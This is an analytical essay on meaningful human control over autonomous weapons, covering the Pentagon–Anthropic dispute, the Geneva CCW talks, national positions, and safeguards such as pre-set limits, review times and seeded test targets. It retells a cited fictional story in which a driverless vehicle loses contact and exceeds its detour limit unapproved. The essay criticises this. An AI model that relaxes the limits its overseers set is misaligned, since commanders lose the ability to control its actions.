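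Both sides have a point, but "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The law of armed conflict doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons as such, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's own agreement with the department refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. Such a clause protects something after the directive changes only if it fixes the requirements as they stood at signing. A contract that names a prohibited use doesn't have this weakness, but it leaves a question about war to whichever companies are suppliers at the time, and the Pentagon can replace a reluctant company with a willing one.

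The Pentagon largely took that course. Puresource News, a little-known site, reports that the administration cancelled its contracts with Anthropic on the grounds that the company was a supply-chain risk, that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits, and that officials still allowed the National Security Agency to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. NSPM-11 then made the approach general by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The exceptions suggest that officials expect some of these products to be hard to replace.

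### Human control or human judgment?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic resembles one that diplomats have had for years. Article 36, a British advocacy group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard along those lines at the CCW's expert group in Geneva. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

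The Lieber Institute sets out three American arguments. The first is that the right human role depends on the circumstances. A defensive system shooting down drones may need less human input than a munition loitering over a city. This argument is sound, and it matches the earlier calculation, where the better default depended on how much harm a mistake would do. The second is that fixed standards would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore the standards. As with ARI's proposed five-second delay, this objection is much weaker for planned strikes.

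The third argument is that accountability always stays with people, so the law needs no separate requirement of control. This is the weakest answer to the critics. A government can hold an officer accountable for a strike that she had no real chance to prevent, which makes her a moral crumple zone. "Good faith" has a similar weakness. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado honestly believed it was a missile, so they would have met a standard that required only honesty.

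Those who prefer "meaningful human control" have to explain what makes control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

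A designer can test for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose engineers show an air defence system 100 airliners, and it holds fire on 97 of them. An officer who approves whatever the display recommends leaves the result at 97. If she instead uses her knowledge of the flight schedules to stop two of the three mistaken shots, the result rises to 99. She has the same approval button in both cases, so having the button can't be what makes her control meaningful.

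The order that led to the shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003 is a useful test of the tracing condition. The officer who told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready had authority over the shot but apparently didn't understand that his order would cause a launch. Perhaps an engineer or a senior commander did understand how automatic mode and the new procedure would interact. If nobody did, the condition was not met, no matter how many people were involved between the computer's output and the launch.

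Neither condition requires someone to be watching at the moment of attack. A Phalanx gun over an empty sea could satisfy both, if its settings were right and the ship's captain knew what it might mistake for a missile. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man probably satisfies neither. Because the theory lets the human role vary, it is closer to the American position than the phrase "human control" suggests. But it is more demanding, because it gives reasons for calling some arrangements inadequate, while the American standard of "appropriate" leaves that judgment to the department using the weapon.

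The theory doesn't specify how many airliners out of 100 a system has to recognise. People also disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and a system that faithfully carried out a commander's reckless policy would be tracking only that commander's reasons. Outsiders would struggle to check either condition because they would need the test results and training records.

### Britain, China and Russia

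Britain's position is close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it declined to require real-time supervision in every case. It gave the example of a ship that, under attack from hypersonic missiles, might need defences that fire faster than a person could react. People would control such a system by setting its operating limits in advance.

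Chinese diplomats use stricter language but apply it to fewer weapons. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning such weapons as unacceptable and regulating acceptable ones that people can suspend at any time.

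If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a stop button would exempt it from a ban, even if the operator had no time to press it. Hardly any real weapon would meet the description, so China could support a ban and still develop most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments. As written, however, China's requirement that people be able to suspend acceptable autonomous weapons is stricter than anything in the American directive. Taken literally, it would exclude a munition that has lost its radio link.

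Russia has opposed new rules most openly. It has argued in its working papers for the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It accepts that there should be a way to intervene and deactivate a weapon, but a 2019 Russian paper allowed either a human operator or a higher-level control system to do this, which suggests that one computer stopping another would be enough.

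All three governments can say they favour human control. Britain allows people to exercise it through a weapon's settings, China emphasises the ability to stop a weapon, and Russia leaves the method to each state. None specifies how much time a person needs to exercise control.

### Two more years in Geneva

These differences shaped the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

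The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The Guardian attributed the collapse of the negotiating mandate to Russian objections. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, lists the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a mandate to develop an instrument over two years. The expert group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and A News reported that a binding protocol is still possible.

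The experts will start from the text they adopted in September, which requires both control and human judgment but doesn't settle whether a person must be able to stop an attack under way. An earlier draft from 2025 was more specific about limits people set in advance, such as the types of target, the area and the length of the operation. These limits are easier to agree on than a requirement that a person be able to stop an attack under way, because armed forces already use them.

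Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The mandate is significant by the standards of the CCW, which hasn't regulated a new kind of weapon in 30 years, but a single state can still block a binding text in 2028.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would bind few of the forces most likely to use such weapons at scale, though it might still make the weapons harder to sell or to use from an ally's territory.

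Armed forces are organising faster than the diplomats. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva mandate runs out. The mission statement in the memo is to build uncrewed forces rapidly and win "the cost exchange", with no mention of human judgment.

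## What can be done when there is no time to approve each engagement?

An armed force that has no time to approve each engagement can still involve people in other ways. Commanders can decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, and save longer reviews for attacks that can wait. Engineers can build displays that make errors easier to notice, and supervisors can shut down a weapon that starts to go wrong. These measures suit different situations. Limits set in advance can help a ship under missile attack, while a longer review helps only if the target will still be there afterward.

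### Setting limits before launch

A commander can approve a mission instead of each shot by limiting the area, the duration, the type of target and the number of attacks. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, describe a commander who lets a system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour inside a marked area. She also sets the confidence level the software must reach before it attacks and the conditions that will make it abort.

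Suppose this system has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each civilian truck for an armoured vehicle, and 48 trucks drive through its area in the hour. If the errors are independent, there is a 62 percent chance that it attacks at least one truck. A 15-minute limit would expose about 12 trucks and cut the chance to 22 percent. But the shorter mission would probably also find only a quarter as many tanks, so the ratio of wrong attacks to right ones would stay the same. To improve that ratio, the commander has to choose a place and time with few civilians, such as a road that police have closed. She can also limit the number of attacks. If she allows only three, a fault that makes the software label every truck as a tank can cause at most three wrong strikes.

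Merel Ekelhof, who has interviewed military staff about how they select targets, argues that people already exercise much of their control long before a weapon hits. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she follows an F-16 pilot on a mission to bomb a military compound. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot doesn't see the target. The pilot also doesn't gather intelligence or analyse the law. Other people have already studied the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the bombs. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. Satellite signals then guide the bombs.

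Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over the attack, and that whether the pilot alone has it may be the wrong question. Roorda (2015) reached a compatible legal conclusion in *NATO's Targeting Process*. He thought that in many situations armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if people followed steps like NATO's and decided when and how to use the weapons.

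The F-16 example shows that the person who releases a weapon needn't be the one who judges the target. But somebody had studied that particular compound, so the example doesn't show that a force can do without anyone judging the particular target. When a commander sends a weapon to search for tanks, nobody has looked at the vehicle it eventually hits.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose treating the machine as a subordinate. They borrow from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, but leave the method to them. They mainly argue that constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. The researcher Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023. She proposed "advance control directives",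 modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and tells it to notify him of any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle sends a report, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once he hears about it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle did what the commander would have wanted.

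The story also shows the proposal's main weakness, since the vehicle relaxed its limits when nobody could enforce them. An armed drone that lost its link might likewise chase a column of trucks out of its permitted area because its commander had wanted them destroyed. He could approve a detour afterwards, but he couldn't undo any attack the drone had already made.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate that June, takes the opposite approach. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits on time, area and targets would have to stop until people had re-evaluated it, and it could not widen those limits without human authorization. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This is the better rule for weapons, because a limit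 that the machine can relax gives the commander little assurance. The drawback is that some weapons will turn back from real targets, sometimes because an enemy has jammed them.

### Unforeseen situations and unknown people

Limits only cover situations that somebody has foreseen. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* favours spreading human judgment across designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of the three. But it accepts that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy that adapts.

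Michael Santoro, a professor of management, answers this objection in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He imagines soldiers who are warned of a threat involving a white van and then see one. They would judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. He adds that when a situation is too new for the model, a stressed soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

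Santoro's argument is weaker on new situations. A soldier who can't tell what a van is carrying may only need to notice that the situation is strange and hold her fire, whereas a model can give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Santoro also assumes that the person knows no more than the system, which isn't true of a soldier who spoke to the driver at a checkpoint that morning. He is more convincing when he argues that a force should decide in advance how many missed threats it will accept to avoid harming civilians, because individual soldiers can't settle that consistently under fire.

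Permission to attack a class of targets also doesn't account for differences between its members. A commander who permits attacks on tanks hasn't decided whether to attack a tank whose crew is waving a white flag. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that Article 36, the British advocacy group, wanted a legal requirement of human control over individual attacks. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill falls between permitting attacks on a whole class and requiring control over each attack. It counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not every tank of a particular model. An operator who selects a formation could have looked at it first.

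The objection is strongest when the targets are people. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, points out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were close, so he authorized his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but he wants people to keep making the decision to kill in close ground combat.

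Ramos's experience supports this only in part, because a person with good information and plenty of context made the mistake. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. That supports using machines to check human decisions more than it supports letting people or machines decide alone.

Wesley and Poynton would also require the most direct human review where systems work among civilians or select people as targets. But they ask why human action should be the standard of safety. By one retired general's account, a soldier who identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. These figures come from different tests, neither in combat. Software can also make more mistakes in total because it examines more vehicles. At these rates,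 a gunner who judged ten vehicles in a day would make two errors, while a fleet of drones that scanned 20,000 would make about 240.

### Protecting time for review

The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes would apply to lethal attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when the decision isn't time-critical. A commander could waive it for a mission if Congress received notice. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that extra time helps less and less after about seven. It also argues that long delays do harm, citing research in which positional updates that arrived about ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe.

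That research concerns old data rather than time to think, so it is weak evidence against a longer review on a screen that keeps updating. Five seconds is also short compared with the driving experiment behind the proposal, where people were still getting better at judging speeds after 20 seconds. ARI accepts that its minimum is necessary but insufficient, and that operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for each recommendation.

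The proposal has a gap when several targets appear together. If a system recommends 12 attacks at once, the same five seconds cover all of them. A single reviewer would have about 0.4 seconds for each before the system could carry out all 12. A minimum time therefore needs a cap on the number of targets per reviewer.

For planned strikes, a cap of 40 targets per reviewer in an eight-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each target. Nine reviewers a day could then have handled the average pace of the American campaign in Iran, about 342 targets a day. A cap wouldn't guarantee attention, because a reviewer could still approve 40 targets in ten minutes and spend the rest of her shift idle. But lack of time would no longer be an excuse, and a commander who wanted more targets would have to find more reviewers.

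An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends that if reviewers can't verify what the software gives them, a force should slow the system or narrow its task until they can. Otherwise, the force should admit that the decision is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. The article also recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible acts. A system could temporarily cut a computer off from a network without asking, because that is easy to undo, but a lethal strike would need a person's approval.

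Withholding irreversible acts by default works well when the force can strike later. When waiting is also irreversible, as when a ship has its last chance to stop a missile, the force has to go back to calculating which default to use.

These delays could make a force lose to a faster enemy. The Cipher Brief article argues that an enemy who removes people from the decision will work at machine speed, while a force that keeps them can't. How much a delay matters depends on how much time there is to begin with. Five seconds uses up half of a ten-second decision window but adds only 0.4 percent to a strike that takes 20 minutes to prepare. A force can also do other work during the review. If a launcher needs four seconds to aim, and aims while the officer is reviewing, a five-second review delays the shot by only one second.

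Speed is also less valuable when the shots are wrong, because a force that fires quickly at decoys or its own aircraft helps its enemy. But the objection that human approval takes too long is still decisive for a ship's last line of defence.

### Helping the reviewer notice errors

A display can show how uncertain the software is about each case. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half of them were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change as they flew. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

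A confidence display helps only if the confidence falls when the software is wrong, and it may not fall in places unlike those in the training data. ARI imagines a naval officer who sees a score of 94 percent and has no time to ask what the other 6 percent covers. Feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data, which Schiff's bill calls for, is more useful. In the case of the school at Minab, a reviewer would probably have learned more from the date when someone last verified the site's label than from any score.

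Designers can also have the reviewer make her own judgment before she sees the machine's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some of them had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. They also take longer, because the reviewer has to look at the evidence before the machine can help her.

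Asking for the operator's judgment first may not be enough. In the simulated drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants gave their own answer first and still changed it about two thirds of the time when the machine disagreed. A better design would hold the attack when the operator and the machine disagree and send the case to someone else. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea. Holding an attack for review is practical only when the attack can be delayed.

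A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But it matters more whether the second source is independent of the first. At Minab, the wrong label was already in the data when staff entered the site into Maven. A reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the original record would have followed the rule and still seen the same wrong label.

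The reviewer must also understand what she is checking. The Cipher Brief article describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained American government computer systems. Because the Pentagon restricts foreigners' access, "digital escorts" in the United States entered the engineers' changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes, so the arrangement satisfied the rule but provided little oversight.

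Vigilance is easier to measure. Airport security software inserts fake images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether she caught them. An armed force could insert false targets into a reviewer's list in the same way. This might also keep the reviewer alert, because people overlook things they rarely see. In a simulated baggage search run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

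False targets are dangerous in a live weapon system. In November 1979, exercise data caused a false alarm. A force should therefore plant test errors first in planning software, where staff have hours to remove them before anyone issues an order. It should plant them in live air defence only with the launchers locked. Reviewers may also start to treat every strange target as a test, and so act more slowly on a real one.

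### Stopping the system instead of the shot

Santoro would have operators monitor the system's overall behaviour instead of trying to overrule single shots. They would intervene when they saw drift, a shift in the system's pattern of attacks away from what its designers expected. This suits fast weapons because a fault may last for hours even if each shot takes a second. A change of place can also cause drift. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition, trained mostly on pictures of the Middle East, was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until the United States added images from there.

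If a fault raised a weapon's share of wrong attacks from 1 percent to 20 percent, a commander who paused it after the second confirmed mistake would stop it after about ten attacks on average. The delay would be much longer if she learned of mistakes only days later, as often happens with strikes on people far from friendly troops. This kind of monitoring can reveal a pattern only after some errors have occurred, so it can't protect the first people a faulty weapon attacks.

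Automatic pauses can start sooner if they respond to signs that appear before anyone confirms a mistake, such as two sensors disagreeing about an object's height or the system proposing far more targets than the radar has detected. Pausing a weapon is riskier than the five-second trading pause of 2010, because the enemy doesn't have to stop and can even trigger the pause by sending out objects that look strange. The pause should therefore usually return the weapon to human approval, so that its crew can still shoot.

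A limit on repeat fire requires a person to renew the weapon's permission after a set number of shots. It is most useful against faults that affect every target. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of a fault that makes all 20 engagements wrong meant one wrong attack on average. If the system must stop after four and a person then recognises the fault half the time, the average falls to 0.6. The limit does little about independent errors, because a person cannot predict a mistake in the fifth shot from four correct ones.

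A software update can change the errors a system makes even when battle conditions stay the same. Wei and Shu recommend that armed forces record which version produced each output and remain able to return to an earlier one. Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require retesting after any significant update to weapons that can attack without human supervision. Retesting takes time, and in a war with daily software changes, a force might have to choose between a tested version and one that can deal with the enemy's latest drone.

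### A base, a drone swarm and an airport

An invented case shows how these measures fit together. Sixty attack drones approach a base at 50 metres a second. The base detects them 5 kilometres away and has to shoot before they come within 1 kilometre, so it has 80 seconds. Airliners fly over the base on their way to land at a nearby airport. If each review takes 10 seconds, two officers can check 16 drones, and the default applies to the other 44.

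The base commander can handle most of the swarm by setting limits in advance. An airliner on a normal 3-degree descent is about 630 metres up when it is 12 kilometres from the runway, so she could allow automatic fire only at small, slow objects that are below 300 metres, outside known helicopter routes, and sending no civil transponder code. She should also limit where the weapons may point, because a shot that misses a drone can hit an aircraft behind it.

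If 54 of the 60 drones meet these conditions, the officers have only six doubtful objects left. Their combined 160 seconds give them about 27 seconds for each, and the system holds fire on any object they can't resolve. Up to six drones may therefore reach the base, so people there need shelters. An enemy could also make drones copy civil transponder codes. If that made 30 objects doubtful, the officers would have only about five seconds for each.

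Both ARI and the House bill would exempt defences from review, which is reasonable for the 54 clear cases. But the exemptions are based on the assumption that the target really is an incoming weapon. If the software labels a light aircraft as an attack drone and the exemption relies on that label, there is no review in which someone could correct the mistake. The base should therefore exempt objects by their height, speed and position, which it can measure, and review any object that is hard to classify.

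Drones at this speed take 20 minutes to fly 60 kilometres. If radars report them at that distance, air traffic controllers can stop departures and divert arrivals before the base has to shoot. In peacetime, engineers can run the software on passing airliners with the weapons locked and count how many it would have attacked. If it would have attacked none in 3,000 flights, the chance of error per flight is probably below 0.1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With five airliners nearby, the chance of attacking at least one would then be below 0.5 percent, provided the software works as well in a raid as it does in peacetime.

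| Measure | Use at this base | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on height, area and direction of fire | Yes | Airliners normally fly above the automatic zone |
| Minimum review time | For doubtful objects only | Reviewing every drone would let most of them through |
| Independent source | Yes | Air traffic controllers know which flights to expect |
| Reviewer's judgment first | In training | It would use up too much of the 27 seconds |
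| Seeded false targets | In drills, with launchers locked | A false track could cause a real launch |
| Automatic pause | Return the affected sector to approval | A complete stop would leave the base undefended |
| Limit on repeat fire | Yes, if an officer can renew it before it runs out | One fault could affect every target |

The limit on repeat fire matters because a single wrong height setting could defeat the main safeguard. If the radar reported every object 350 metres too low, an airliner at 630 metres would appear to be at 280 metres, inside the automatic zone. Its speed and transponder code should still prevent an attack, which is a good reason to require several conditions that don't depend on the same sensor.

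### Recording whether a veto works

A force can find out whether its veto works by recording response times, override rates and the share of errors planted as tests that reviewers catch. For each warning, it should record when it appeared, when the reviewer answered, when the deadline passed and how many other targets the reviewer was handling. The share of answers that came too late, especially in the busiest minutes, matters more than the average response time. If that share is high, the force needs more reviewers or fewer targets. If reviewers answer in time but miss the errors, they need better information or training.

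The override rate means little by itself, because a low rate can come from good software or careless review. To interpret it, a force can also plant errors on purpose and recheck the reviewer's decisions later, without a deadline. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 real proposals, and the later check shows that 12 of the 30 were wrong. If she also caught 40 of 100 planted errors, she probably caught about 40 percent of the real ones. Her 12 catches would then imply about 30 wrong proposals, of which she missed about 18.

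This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If she catches only 20 percent of real errors, there were about 60 and she missed 48. More seeds make the estimate more precise. If she catches 40 out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for her catch rate implies about 24 to 40 real errors. If she catches eight out of 20, the range is about 19 to 63. But 100 seeds would add a tenth to her workload, so a force would have to spread them over weeks or pool the results of several reviewers.

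Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, like the Senate committee's draft defence bill, would require targeting records and a store of incident reports. The records would have to cover what operators did, but the bill would require record-keeping only "to the maximum extent practicable". The incident reports would include cases where a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody attacked that target. The bill would also let operators report problems without fear of reprisal.

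Measuring reviewers can also change how they behave. If commanders reward a high override rate, a reviewer can produce one by rejecting targets at random. This would show in her results, because she would reject about the same share of seeded errors as of correct targets, such as 10 percent of each. Her veto is a useful check only if she rejects wrong targets more often than correct ones, so a force has to record both rates.
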